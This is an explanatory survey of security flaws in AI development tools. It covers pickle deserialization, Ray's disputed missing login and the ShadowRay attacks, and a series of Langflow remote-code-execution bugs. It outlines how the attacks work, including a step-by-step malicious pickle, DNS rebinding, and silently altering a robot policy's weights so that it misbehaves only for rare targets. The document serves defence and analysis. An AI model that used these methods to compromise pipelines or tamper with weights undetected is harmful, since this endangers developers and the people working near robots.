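# Security of the Software Tools Used to Build AI Systems

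## The tools, the pipeline and the common kinds of flaw

An AI development tool is software that people use to make, test, store, serve or connect AI models. These tools include robotics simulators, training libraries, the registries from which developers download finished models, and workflow builders such as Langflow and n8n, where users join models, data sources and services into an automated sequence. The tools are distinct from the model itself, which is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a training program has adjusted until the model does its task. Much AI safety research is about how those weights come to produce good or bad behaviour. The security of the tools raises the prior question of whether the weights in use are the ones that the developer's own training produced.

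The tools are ordinary programs, and security researchers keep finding flaws in them that are common in other software. For example, a server takes commands from anyone who can reach it, or a data file runs a program when someone opens it. Such a flaw in a web shop exposes the shop and its customers, while one in an AI development tool may also expose the model being built, and therefore everyone who later relies on it. Pipeline integrity is the assurance that only those authorized to change the data, code and weights have done so.

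### A robot-arm policy, from simulator to workflow

The UR10e is an industrial arm with six joints. *Training a Reach Policy for Real Robot Deployment*, a tutorial for NVIDIA's robot-learning framework, Isaac Lab, shows how to train the arm to move its wrist to any position and angle within a set space. The training takes place in a robotics simulator, software that models a robot and its surroundings so that developers can train and test a control program without hardware. The control program is a small neural network, which roboticists call a policy. Sixty times a second, it takes in 19 numbers (the position and speed of each joint, plus seven that describe the target) and outputs six, one small turn per joint. The tutorial trains 4,096 simulated arms in parallel, and one to three hours on a graphics processor is usually enough. Based on the layer sizes in the tutorial, the finished policy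 has about 47,000 weights.

During training, the simulator reads a description of the robot and the task. Every 50 rounds, the training script writes a checkpoint, which is a file containing the weights and related training state. The script that tests the policy loads the newest checkpoint in the newest folder unless the user names another. Anyone who can add files to that folder can therefore influence which policy the developer tests next.

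The tutorial requires no password on a single workstation. NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab* covers the same kind of training as a job on a shared computing cluster, where the user needs a credential for the shared data store. The sample job installs a video package from the internet partway through, then saves its checkpoints in a shared dataset. The dataset also contains a file in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, and loading a pickle file can run code.

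Developers also use simulated worlds built by others. LeRobot, a robot-learning library from the company Hugging Face, downloads them with one line of code. Hugging Face's *Loading Environments from the Hub* warns that this runs third-party Python code. Users must set a flag to consent, and the company recommends specifying the exact version. In Hugging Face's *Generalist Robot Policy Evaluation in Simulation with NVIDIA Isaac Lab-Arena and LeRobot*, a single command downloads both a trained policy and the simulated world to test it in.

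Every later step copies, converts or runs the checkpoint. NVIDIA's own route passes it, with two settings files, to the software that drives the real arm. The settings matter as much as the weights, because the arm will move incorrectly unless it scales each output exactly as the simulator did, at about 3.6 degrees per unit. Isaac Lab's *Exporting Policies with LEAPP* describes a converter that repackages a checkpoint for other software, then replays recorded inputs to check that the new file gives the same outputs as the old one. This catches conversion faults, but it would miss any changes someone had made to the checkpoint beforehand, because the new file is compared with the altered one.

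A team that wants to share the policy or store it safely uploads it to a registry. One registry, the Hugging Face Hub, holds over two million models by Hugging Face's count. NVIDIA's tutorial doesn't cover this step, but the two companies' tools already work together. In Hugging Face's *LeIsaac × LeRobot EnvHub*, users steer a small robot arm in an Isaac Lab simulation, upload the recordings to the Hub and train on them with LeRobot.

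To upload files in Hugging Face's *Imitation Learning on Real-World Robots*, the user logs in with a write-access token, a string of characters that serves as a password. The login command also saves the token among the machine's stored credentials. An optional service that plots training progress needs a separate login. According to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*, what a thief can do with a stolen token depends on its type. A read token gives access to every repository its owner can read, including private ones. A write token also allows changes to every repository its owner can change, while a fine-grained token can be limited to a single model. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) added presets ranging from read-only to full access. If an ordinary write token is stored on the training machine, a break-in there endangers every model the token's owner can edit, including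 the arm's policy.

Users also download files from the registry. Hugging Face's *Cheat sheet* gives commands for resuming training from the latest checkpoint on the Hub, or for starting from a stranger's policy and refining it. A changed file in the registry can therefore reach the next training run as well as the next robot.

A network of 47,000 weights is small enough to run beside the arm, but policies that work from camera images are often much larger and need a processor that the robot does not carry. In Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* (2025), a program on the robot sends images and joint positions over the network to an inference server, which runs the policy and returns a batch of movements. The robot carries these out while the server computes the next batch. *Async Inference*, from the robot-arm maker Trossen Robotics, recommends this arrangement for slow models. The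 server receives whatever the cameras see and controls how the robot moves. It also reads the checkpoint, which requires at least a read token if the repository is private. The computer on the robot may hold a write token as well, because one mode in Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)* uploads recordings to the Hub at intervals while the arm works.

The last component in the pipeline decides when the arm should move. Suppose that a warehouse uses a workflow builder for this. An order arrives by email, a language model picks out the item, a database returns its position, and the workflow sends that position to the inference server. To do this, the workflow builder holds the mailbox password, the database login, the key to the language model's paid service and, if the inference server requires one, a credential for that too. It never handles the policy's weights, but it may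 well hold more credentials than any other machine in the chain. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that a model that only produces text may misinform people, but its errors have effects outside the conversation once an application gives it access to files, databases or robots.

### Five kinds of flaw

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains a public dictionary of software weaknesses. Its April 2026 list, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, contains 17 of them. Four are specific to AI, and the other 13 occur in all kinds of software. The list includes code injection, unsafe deserialization and path traversal. It does not include missing authentication or hard-coded credentials, although both matter a good deal for AI development tools.

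*Missing authentication* means a program performs a sensitive function without checking who sent the request. An attacker can then do anything the function allows. MITRE's *CWE-306* traces some cases to a second channel that the developer assumed was private. That description would fit an inference server whose developer expected requests only from the server's own robot.

*Code injection* occurs when a program builds code from external input and then runs it. One example in MITRE's *CWE-94* is a short script that prompts the user for a list of numbers and passes the input to Python's `eval` function. If the user types a command instead, the script runs it.

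Serializing packs a program's objects into a file or message, and deserializing rebuilds them from it. *Unsafe deserialization* lets the sender run code during the rebuilding, as pickle does. MITRE's *CWE-502* rates this weakness as often prevalent in AI products.

*Path traversal* affects programs that accept a file name from outside and expect the file to be in a particular folder. An attacker can supply a name that contains directions out of that folder, which makes the program open a file elsewhere on the disk. The attacker could then obtain a stored token if the program reads the file, or overwrite a checkpoint if the program writes to it.

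*Hard-coded credentials* are passwords or keys that the developer has written into the software. They are the same in every copy, so anyone who has read one copy can get into the others. A default password is similar, except that users can change it, though they might not. The cloud version of the LeIsaac simulator comes with a default password, which Hugging Face publishes in the instructions.

The worst outcome of most of these flaws is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. Code injection and unsafe deserialization can lead to it directly. Missing authentication often contributes by letting a stranger send the harmful text or file.

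### CVE numbers, KEV lists and CVSS scores

MITRE's dictionary names kinds of flaw, while a CVE is the public identifier of one known vulnerability in a particular product. It consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) republishes the records. A typical NVD entry gives the product (LeRobot), the affected versions (up to 0.5.1), the flaw (unsafe deserialization over a connection without authentication), the consequence (code execution) and the source (the security company VulnCheck, in April 2026). These details establish that somebody found and described a flaw, but not whether anyone has attacked it.

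Defenders consult lists of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) to see which flaws attackers have already used. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has published one since 2021, chiefly to tell federal agencies what to patch first. VulnCheck keeps its own, longer list. A flaw can be on one list but not the other, so "on the KEV list" is ambiguous unless the list is named. MITRE's examples of missing authentication include a flaw in a workflow management product that let every request through by default, and this flaw is on CISA's list. Both lists depend on somebody noticing an attack, so a flaw that appears on neither may still have been exploited.

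The CVSS score, from 0 to 10, rates severity: how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, with no estimate of how likely it is. In version 3.1 of the system, a flaw that anyone can exploit over a network, without a password or a victim's help, earns 3.9 points for ease. If the damage stays within the vulnerable program, the formula then adds

6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

where C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each takes the value 0, 0.22 or 0.56. High losses on all three bring the total to 9.8, which counts as critical. A high loss on any one of them alone gives 7.5, whichever one it is.

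### Stolen, encrypted and altered weights

The formula treats the three losses as interchangeable. To the owner of the robot arm they are very different events.

Confidentiality fails when an intruder copies the checkpoint. The owner loses a trade secret, and a competitor gets the policy without paying for its training, but the arm works as well as before. Availability fails when the intruder encrypts the checkpoint and demands money for the key. The arm may stop, or fail to start the next morning, and the owner soon knows something is wrong. The owner can recover by restoring a backup or by retraining, which takes a few hours for this policy but could take far longer for a large language model.

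Integrity fails when the intruder changes the weights and leaves everything else in place. The arm still works, the new list of 47,000 numbers looks much like the old one, and the altered policy might behave properly for nearly every target. Suppose it misbehaves only for targets inside a cube two centimetres across. The UR10e's practice space in NVIDIA's tutorial measures 50 by 25 by 20 centimetres, so the cube fills about one part in 3,000 of it, and a test with a thousand random targets would miss the cube nearly three times in four. Logs may not help either, because injected code's actions often go unlogged, as MITRE notes. Provenance, a checkable record of where a file came from and how its makers produced it, would expose the change, provided that someone made the record before the intruder arrived and then compares the file with it.

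The same break-in can allow all three. An intruder who could encrypt a checkpoint could usually have altered it instead, so a ransom demand is evidence that someone had the opportunity to tamper with the checkpoint, but only weak evidence that anyone did.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Silent alteration is hard to see, so judging how much to worry about it requires several kinds of evidence. Analyzing how the tools are designed can explain why certain flaws recur. Vulnerability reports establish that a flaw existed in a particular version and what an attacker could have done with it. Researchers count such flaws across many tools to learn how common they are, though the totals also depend on how hard people have looked.

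None of that involves a real attacker. Honeypots are decoy servers that researchers leave open to attack, and they record what intruders try once they find a tool. Internet scans provide estimates of how many real installations intruders could reach. Incidents show what has happened to victims, at least where somebody noticed. Researchers use laboratory experiments to test whether an attacker with access to the pipeline could change a model's behaviour and escape detection, because real incidents may be too few or too poorly documented to settle the question. They also test which of these attacks a scanner, a safer file format or a digital signature would stop.

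## Why the design of AI tools invites familiar flaws

Programmers have known for decades that a server should check who is sending it commands, and that opening a stranger's file should not run a stranger's program. AI development tools break these rules for several reasons. The usual way of saving a model in Python produces a file that can run code when it is loaded, and many tools exist to run code that users send them. Developers often wrote these tools for private networks, chose default settings for convenience, and released new versions faster than anyone could review them. All of these reasons may apply to one tool, but each explains some flaws better than others. Most of the reasons have come up in a long dispute over Ray, a tool that spreads AI jobs over many machines.

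### Files that can run code

In Python, the language of most AI research, the quickest way to save a model is pickle. A pickle file holds a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python follows them in order when someone loads the file. It keeps intermediate results on a pile, which programmers call a stack. Most instructions just put a number or a piece of text on the pile, but some look up a function by name or call it. A file that does nothing except print a word needs five steps:

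1. Find the function `print` in Python's built-in library and put it on the pile.
2. Put the text "hello" on top.
3. Wrap the text as a set of arguments, the form in which a function takes its inputs.
4. Take the function and its arguments off the pile, call the function, and put the result back.
5. Stop, and return whatever is on top.

The word appears on the screen while the file is loading. The program loading the file then receives an empty value instead of a model and will probably stop with an error. Checking the result is too late, because the function has already run. A more carefully written file could make the same call, discard the result and then rebuild a genuine model, so the user would notice nothing.

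The first step works for any function that the loading program can import. Python's standard library has functions that delete files, open network connections and start other programs, so someone who writes a pickle file can do almost anything that the person loading it could do. Ordinary checkpoints also rely on these calls, because they store weights in objects from a library such as PyTorch, and pickle rebuilds each object by calling one of the library's functions. A loader that refused every call would therefore reject most genuine checkpoints. It could instead allow only functions on an approved list, and safer file formats avoid the calls altogether.

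Researchers had good reasons to adopt pickle. It comes with Python and can save almost any object with one line of code, without a prior description of the object's structure. This suits checkpoints, whose contents change whenever a researcher tries something new. Python's documentation warns users to load only pickle data that they trust, and researchers can usually trust files they saved themselves on the same machine. The habit became dangerous when people started to exchange checkpoints through public registries, and when programmers used pickle for network messages, as LeRobot's programmers did for messages between the robot and the inference server.

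If the file format is a major cause, flaws should cluster in the functions that load saved models. *Introducing ÆSIR*, from the security company Trend Micro, offers a partial test. ÆSIR is a system in which AI agents search code for flaws and human researchers check the results. The company lists 21 flaws found since mid-2025 and labels 12 of them as unsafe deserialization. Ten of those 12 are in software from the Chinese company Tencent, several of them in functions with names such as `restore_checkpoint` and `load_pretrained`. These results are consistent with the file format being a major cause, but ÆSIR looks for known kinds of flaw, including deserialization, and ten similar flaws at one company may reflect that company's coding habits.

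For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected developers' discussions from Hugging Face and the code-hosting site GitHub, trained a classifier that picked out 312,868 posts about security, and analysed a sample of 753 by hand. Unsafe deserialization was among the most frequent problems, along with incompatible versions of the libraries that projects depend on. This is better evidence that unsafe deserialization is widespread, since the developers were not looking for one kind of flaw. It does not show that the flaw is more common in AI projects than in other Python projects, because the sample contained only AI projects.

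Pickle also has little to do with the attacks on Ray, where an intruder could simply send the code as a job.

### Running code on request

Ray is designed to run other people's code. A user sends a program, called a job, to a group of machines, called a cluster, and Ray runs the job across them. Marimo, a notebook tool in which researchers write and run Python piece by piece, is also designed to run users' code, as is part of Langflow, whose server had a function for checking code that users wrote. The makers of such tools can't follow the usual advice never to run code from outside, so they have to decide who may send it.

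For years, Ray left that decision to the network around it. In 2023, researchers at the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI reported flaws in Ray that led to five CVEs. By the time Anyscale, which develops Ray, replied in its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), it had fixed four of the five. One of the four let a malformed web address make Ray's dashboard, the web page for managing a cluster, run an attacker's code. Anyscale called this a bug and not a vulnerability because it gave an attacker no new powers. Anyone who could send the malformed address could also send the same code as an ordinary job.

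The remaining report, CVE-2023-48022, concerned the missing login. Anyscale held that this was not "a vulnerability, or even a bug", because Ray's security boundary lay outside the cluster and users had to keep untrusted machines from reaching it. The company also said it had left authentication out because users might trust it too much and neglect the network protections they needed. This is a reasonable worry, since a weak login could encourage people to put a cluster online. Anyscale accepted that others might reasonably disagree, and promised to add authentication in a later release as an extra layer of defence.

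Bishop Fox classed the same behaviour as missing authentication for a critical function. Anyone who could reach the cluster could submit jobs, delete other people's jobs and read sensitive information. Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* reported that the firm's advisory described obtaining highly privileged credentials for the Amazon cloud account where Ray was installed. Bishop Fox also objected, in comments quoted by SecurityWeek, that even administrators who turned on the authentication offered by Ray's encrypted connections could not give users different permissions. They therefore could not let a colleague view the dashboard without also letting them run code.

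Both sides agreed on how Ray behaved but disagreed about who would be on the network. Anyscale's argument holds where everyone who can reach the cluster already has the right to run code on it, as in a small laboratory with its own machines. But in a company where the sales department's laptops share the network, an intruder on one of those laptops gains a great deal by reaching Ray. The argument also relies on every user reading and following the instructions. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022*, the entry in the US vulnerability database, is still labelled "Disputed", with a note of the company's position.

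### From a private network to the internet

Many users did not follow the instructions. By late 2023, attackers were taking over Ray clusters that owners had left open to the internet, mining cryptocurrency and stealing passwords and data. Oligo Security, which sells protection for running software, made the attacks public in March 2024 under the name ShadowRay. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* described the clusters as misconfigured, and the company released a tool that let owners check whether theirs were exposed.

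Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, reported a new campaign that Oligo discovered in November 2025 and that may have begun in September 2024. The attackers sent test jobs to clusters across the internet and noted which ones ran them. Once inside a cluster, they used Ray's own scheduling to start their software on every machine. They looked for expensive graphics processors, limited their cryptocurrency mining to about 60% of a cluster's capacity so that the owner would be slower to notice, and shut down rival gangs' mining programs. After the code-hosting site GitLab removed their account on 5 November, they set up a repository on GitHub within days. They lost it on 17 November and opened another the same day.

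Lumelsky and Elbaz remark that the attackers did not need to exploit a vulnerability, because Ray's ordinary features let them do what they wanted. Anyscale had described Ray similarly two years earlier. The campaign confirmed that description but undermined the company's remedy of relying on owners to keep clusters private.

Oligo estimated that more than 230,000 Ray servers were on the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its first investigation. The estimate is rough because it includes some honeypots, and exposed servers have not necessarily been compromised. The size of the increase is also unclear, since a chart caption in the same post calls it tenfold, which would put the earlier figure nearer 20,000. Even so, the number exposed is far too high, because Ray belongs on a private network.

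Other attackers have treated Ray as one target among many. Morag (2026), in *Threat Alert*, described a criminal group called TeamPCP, which in December 2025 began a campaign against open Ray dashboards and open installations of Docker, Kubernetes and Redis, which are general-purpose tools for running programs or storing data. The group automated old methods on a large scale, and Morag found little that was technically new. Morag counted 185 compromised servers, but these came from the attacks on Docker, so the figure does not show how many Ray clusters the group took over. SentinelOne's *PCPJack* describes a program that spread through a similar set of services, including Ray, removed traces of TeamPCP and stole credentials.

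Anyscale could fairly blame the owners' mistakes for these campaigns, but not for CVE-2025-62593, which affected developers who ran Ray on their own laptops without exposing it to the internet. Saglam (2026) explained the flaw for Anyscale in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*. A web page open in the developer's browser could try to send a job to the copy of Ray on the same computer. To prevent this, Ray rejected requests with the label that browsers normally use to identify themselves, but Firefox and Safari let a page change that label. Browsers also stop a page on one site from communicating freely with another, but attackers could get around this with DNS rebinding, which makes the browser treat the attacker's site and the developer's machine as the same site. The developer only had to visit a malicious page, or a page with a malicious advertisement, for the attack to work.

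GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 9.6 and blames the Ray team's "longstanding decision" not to authenticate requests. Anyscale fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025. On 17 August 2026, CISA added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies three days to act, which The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* described as one of CISA's tightest deadlines. This flaw is stronger evidence against the original design than the attacks on misconfigured clusters are, because a developer's laptop was the kind of trusted setting where a login had seemed unnecessary.

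Some exposed tools, however, were meant to be on the internet. Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity point out in *Same Target, Different Playbooks* that Langflow's makers designed one way of running it for the internet, so that outsiders could try a workflow without installing anything. The old assumption that tools would run in trusted laboratories cannot explain flaws in software that its makers intended to put online.

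### Convenient defaults and stored keys

Ray 2.52.0 also introduced the authentication that Anyscale had promised two years earlier. When enabled, it requires every machine in a cluster, and everyone who sends it jobs, to present the same secret token. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, called authentication "a missing layer" in Ray's security, which is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier view that nothing was wrong. The announcement described the feature as opt-out, but Saglam's 2026 post acknowledged that users had to opt in. Anyone who installed the new version without turning the feature on still had an open cluster.

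VulnCheck considered the default setting a vulnerability in itself. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* rates it 9.3 out of 10, and the company assigned it a CVE number but marked the number as rejected within a week. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* gives two reasons: the number conflicted with the existing CVE for Ray's missing login, and the setting was not a valid vulnerability under "the vendor's product security model". A maker can therefore sometimes keep an insecure default out of the CVE system by declaring it intentional, so anyone who measures the security of AI tools by counting CVEs will miss some design choices.

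Anyscale is changing the default anyway, in stages. Version 2.59 turns on token authentication when a script starts a new cluster on its own machine. A user who starts a cluster by hand without having created a token still gets an open cluster and a warning. In version 2.61, according to Ray's guide to token authentication, the same command fails unless the user has created a token or explicitly turned authentication off. Anyscale may be moving slowly partly because existing users' clusters will stop working after the upgrade until every machine has the token.

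The new login does not fix all the old problems. Users share a single token, so Ray cannot distinguish a colleague who may only view the dashboard from one who may also run jobs. The token also crosses the network as readable text unless the administrator adds encryption. Saglam still advises users to keep Ray inside a network they control.

Default settings help explain why AI tools are open to attack, and the credentials stored in these tools give attackers a good reason to try. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM, a gateway through which an organisation's programs can reach many language models. The intruders collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency. Reiter and colleagues ran deliberately vulnerable copies of Langflow, one of them with automatic login switched on, and found that one attacker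 wanted credentials while another wanted computing power. *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that, after breaking into a Marimo notebook, an intruder took only eight seconds to reach the gateway machine that guards access to an internal network, so the necessary login details were presumably easy to find.

Storing many keys in one place makes an existing flaw much more damaging, and it gives people with no interest in AI a reason to attack the tool.

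### Releases that outpace review

According to Trend Micro, the defining challenge of AI security is that AI development moves faster than security research. In August 2025, for example, NVIDIA fixed two flaws that Trend Micro had reported in Isaac GR00T, software for controlling robots, and by November Trend Micro had found ways around both fixes. Nguyen and colleagues found that developers' reports of security problems were growing much faster than the number of CVEs, so the official record also lags behind what developers know.

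Review is falling behind in other software too. Trend Micro reports more than 48,000 new CVEs across all software in 2025, 38% more than in 2023. Speed may therefore explain why AI tools have many flaws, but not why they would have more than other new software.

It also does not explain the central flaw in Ray. By the time Anyscale replied to the researchers in November 2023, it had fixed the four ordinary bugs, two of them before the CVEs appeared. Ray went another two years without even an optional login, although everyone involved had known from the start that it was missing. The dangers of pickle are just as well known. Faster review would catch more coding mistakes and incomplete fixes, but it would not fix problems that the maker knows about and has decided to leave.

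### Are library flaws more urgent than attacks on models?

Public discussion of AI security often concerns attacks on a model's behaviour, such as hiding instructions in text the model will read (prompt injection), altering an image so that the model misreads it, or corrupting its training data. Trend Micro, whose security business is now called TrendAI, accepts that these dangers are real but argues that flaws in the software libraries are more urgent. Attacks on a model often require knowledge of its architecture and give unreliable results. A deserialization flaw lets an attacker run code every time, whatever the model is for, and anyone who understands ordinary software can exploit it. The company adds that a chatbot tricked into producing offensive text is embarrassing but recoverable, while flaws in robot software affect machines that work alongside people.

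Trend Micro's point about reliability holds once the attacker has reached the flawed code, but reaching it can be difficult. To exploit a flaw in a function that loads checkpoints, the attacker may first have to persuade somebody to load a malicious file, and people respond unpredictably. The argument is strongest for an open server that reads pickle messages or an open Ray cluster, because the attacker can exploit these without anyone's help.

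Its comparison of the damage is less fair, because it compares a mild attack on a model with a severe flaw in a library. As Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observed, a model's errors have wider effects once it can use files, databases or robots. A successful prompt injection against the warehouse workflow could send the arm to the wrong shelf even if the libraries had no flaws.

Defenders can also remove library flaws with an update. Nguyen and colleagues found that developers' discussions of problems with models and data often contained no concrete solution. It makes sense to repair a library first when a fix is available and attackers are already using the flaw, but this immediate priority does not make attacks on models a smaller problem over the next ten years.

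Most attacks so far have not required any understanding of the model. People can mine cryptocurrency on a Ray cluster without knowing what it was training. Changing a model unnoticed takes more knowledge. An intruder who gained access to the robot arm's policy through a library flaw could copy, delete or encrypt it without knowing how it works, but to make the arm fail only for targets inside one small cube, they would have to learn something about the policy and its training.

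Trend Micro has a commercial interest in the argument too, as it made the case while launching its own system for finding library flaws.

### Growing pains or lasting design?

These flaws may not need an explanation specific to AI. Reiter and colleagues attribute much of the trouble in AI products to rapid adoption and to the newness of many products, whose makers overlook basic principles of security. On this view, the flaws will become rarer as the tools mature and their makers hire security staff. TeamPCP's campaign supports this to some extent, because the group attacked Ray with the same methods it used on general-purpose software. Ray's gradual move to a compulsory token also looks like a sign that the product is maturing.

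The flaws may instead come from the tools' design, in which case age alone will not fix them. Pickle will still run code in ten years, and tools like Ray will still exist to run other people's programs. Anyscale's experience supports this view in one respect. The company considered authentication and rejected it because of what Ray was for, rather than overlooking it through haste or inexperience.

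If basic flaws come from a project's youth, they should become rarer as it ages, even if it keeps the same file formats and the same assumptions about its network. The design explanation predicts that they will continue at much the same rate until the makers change the design, and then drop quickly. Ray offers a natural experiment because its default changes at known versions. Researchers could scan for exposed clusters and compare the share that accepts jobs without a token before and after version 2.61. They would need to separate upgraded clusters from abandoned ones, which might run an old version for years.

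Researchers could also match each AI tool with a non-AI tool of similar age, size and popularity, then look for flaws in both with the same methods and for the same length of time. Similar results would suggest that the flaws are growing pains of young software. If the AI tools had more unsafe deserialization in particular, that would suggest pickle is a cause. More cases of missing authentication among AI tools that run users' code would suggest that the assumption of a private network is a cause. Neither Trend Micro's list nor the study by Nguyen and colleagues can settle the question, because both concentrate on AI software.

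Equal effort matters because attention alone can change the counts. Reiter and colleagues knew of only one Langflow vulnerability exploited before 2026, but had added 11 more by August of that year. Langflow's code may have become worse, or the tool may have gained more users, but attackers may also have only just started looking for flaws that had been there for some time.

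## Vulnerability reports on workflow builders

Developers of the workflow builder Langflow have repeatedly had to fix the same weakness. The tool runs Python code that its users write, so anyone who can get code to the part of the server that runs it can take over the server. In early 2025 a researcher found a way to do this without logging in. The developers fixed that flaw, but until the end of 2026 researchers kept finding other ways in, including some that earlier fixes had left open. Another workflow builder, n8n, tries to confine the code that users write, but researchers keep finding ways for that code to escape.

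### A code checker that ran the code

Langflow, open-source software backed by DataStax and IBM, already had four CVEs when Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, examined it for the security company Horizon3. Sunkavally doubted that these were real vulnerabilities, because they seemed to assume that the attacker had a password or that the owner had turned the login off. Langflow lets every logged-in user run Python on the server without a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach. Anyscale had defended Ray with much the same argument. Sunkavally looked instead for an attack that would work without a password on a server with the login turned on, and spotted a suspicious piece of code within minutes.

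The flaw, CVE-2025-3248, was in an endpoint (a server address that accepts one kind of request) that checked Python code for mistakes without requiring a login. It extracted the import statements and function definitions, tried the imports, and passed the definitions to `exec`, Python's function for running code. This looks safe because defining a function in Python does not run its body.

Python does evaluate some other parts of a function definition as soon as it reads them. One is the default value, which the function uses when its caller does not supply one. It is usually a plain number or word, but it can be any expression. If it is `print("hello")`, the word appears on the screen even though nobody has called the function. Another is the decorator, a line above the definition that wraps the function in another one, often to make it require a login. Sunkavally put a command in a decorator,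 and the checker ran it. Another researcher then did the same with a default value.

Langflow 1.3.0 fixed the flaw by requiring a login for the endpoint. The checker still evaluated decorators and default values. This was a reasonable choice because logged-in users could run code anyway, but it left the login as the only protection.

The fix was also slow to reach users. Sunkavally reported the flaw on 22 February 2025 and tried three more channels over the next four days. The developers merged a fix on 5 March and released it on 31 March. Langflow's source code is public, so for those 26 days anyone who followed the changes could have identified the flaw, while users had no fixed release to install.

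### A public endpoint that accepted a stranger's workflow

The next serious flaw, CVE-2026-33017, could not be fixed by requiring a login. Langflow users can publish a workflow, for example as a chatbot, and share a link that works for visitors without an account. The endpoint that builds and runs public workflows therefore has to accept unauthenticated requests.

That endpoint normally loaded the saved workflow from the server's database, but if the caller supplied a workflow definition, it ran that instead. The option was meant to let logged-in users test a change in the editor before saving it. A workflow definition includes Python code for each component, and Langflow runs some of this code while putting the workflow together, so an attacker's code would run even if the workflow never finished. The attacker needed only the identifier of a public workflow, which the shared link could reveal.

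The researcher who reported the flaw on 25 February 2026 explained on HackerNoon that they had read the earlier fixes to see what the developers considered a vulnerability, then looked for the same pattern elsewhere. Two endpoints accepted the same definition and passed it to the same code, but only one required a login. The right fix was to make the public endpoint ignore definitions from visitors and run only what the owner had saved.

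*depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow* (Levin, 2026) had already described the flaw on 10 February, after the security company depthfirst found it with its own code-analysis system. Levin locked the workflow against changes before attacking it, but the attack still worked because the server never used the saved version. Levin also explained that ordinary scanners have trouble with Langflow because its main feature is running outside code. A scanner that flags every place where this happens will flag that feature repeatedly, so a useful tool has to work out which of those places a stranger can reach.

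Levin wrote that Langflow had contained the flaw "until recently". Yet the second researcher attacked version 1.7.3, then the latest stable release, six times and succeeded every time.

Langflow's developers merged a fix for CVE-2026-33017 on 10 March. The release notes for version 1.8.2 mentioned the fix, and two public databases, NVD and GitHub's, listed that version as safe. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), writing for the software company JFrog in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, could not find the change in the 1.8.2 code, so they tried the published attack on it. The attack worked on both the Python package and the ready-made container image. The developers confirmed that 1.9.0 would be the first repaired release, but it was not yet available on 26 March. Some users had asked for the 1.8.2 container image to get the fix. They were left with a vulnerable server that they had good reason to think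 was safe, while attackers were already using the flaw. NVD's corrected record, *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), gives 1.9.0 as the fixed version.

Version 1.9.0 may not have fully fixed the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, describes the same endpoint accepting code in the same field. It lists 1.9.0 and 1.9.1 as affected and 1.9.2 as fixed, but doesn't explain what was wrong with the earlier fix. Engelberg and Ouzan had found that a test build of 1.9.0 resisted the published attack. Someone may have found another way to reach the field, or the June entry may duplicate the old flaw with the wrong version numbers.

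### Automatic login

The login that protected the code checker did not require a password by default. Langflow automatically signed every visitor to its visual editor in as a superuser, an account with full control. This default is convenient on a laptop with one user. From version 1.5, according to Langflow's documentation, most requests from other programs needed a key even when automatic login was on.

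IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026) explains how an attacker could get around the login requirement. The automatic login endpoint gave a superuser token to anyone who asked. An attacker could send that token to the code checker, which then ran the attacker's code as it had in 2025. This combination, CVE-2026-9198, affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. The March 2025 fix had therefore never protected a server with default settings. Sunkavally had tested the original flaw with the login turned on, as it was on most Langflow servers exposed to the internet at the time, so those tests did not reveal the gap.

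Turning off automatic login did not always secure a Langflow server. Langflow created a superuser account with hard-coded credentials and was supposed to delete it when the owner turned automatic login off. But a safeguard kept any account that had been used, and automatic login counted as use. *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability*, an entry in Horizon3's catalogue, warns that servers still accepted the well-known password after their owners had followed the usual advice to turn automatic login off. A bulletin from IBM (2026) lists a hard-coded credential in the same versions, and the developers fixed that flaw in version 1.10.2.

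Langflow then had authentication problems in its support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI applications find and use outside tools. It can offer its workflows as MCP tools. Its 2025 documentation stated that the MCP endpoints "never require authentication", although most other endpoints did by then. A later version checked whether the server's mode was on a list of modes that required a key. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* explains that the list omitted the default mode, so a caller without credentials became the superuser if a related component was running. IBM called this "an incomplete fix of a prior remediation".

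That August bulletin describes two more flaws that had been fixed in one place but not in another. Langflow had kept some old endpoints after replacing them, and they lacked the check that stopped one user from running another's private workflows. The public workflow endpoint also accepted a list of file names without checking it properly, so a stranger could read files on the server. The developers had guarded one part of the file's address against this, but the attack used a different part. Another August bulletin from IBM (2026) reported that a new public endpoint, which AI agents use to communicate with each other, lacked a guard that the older public endpoints already had.

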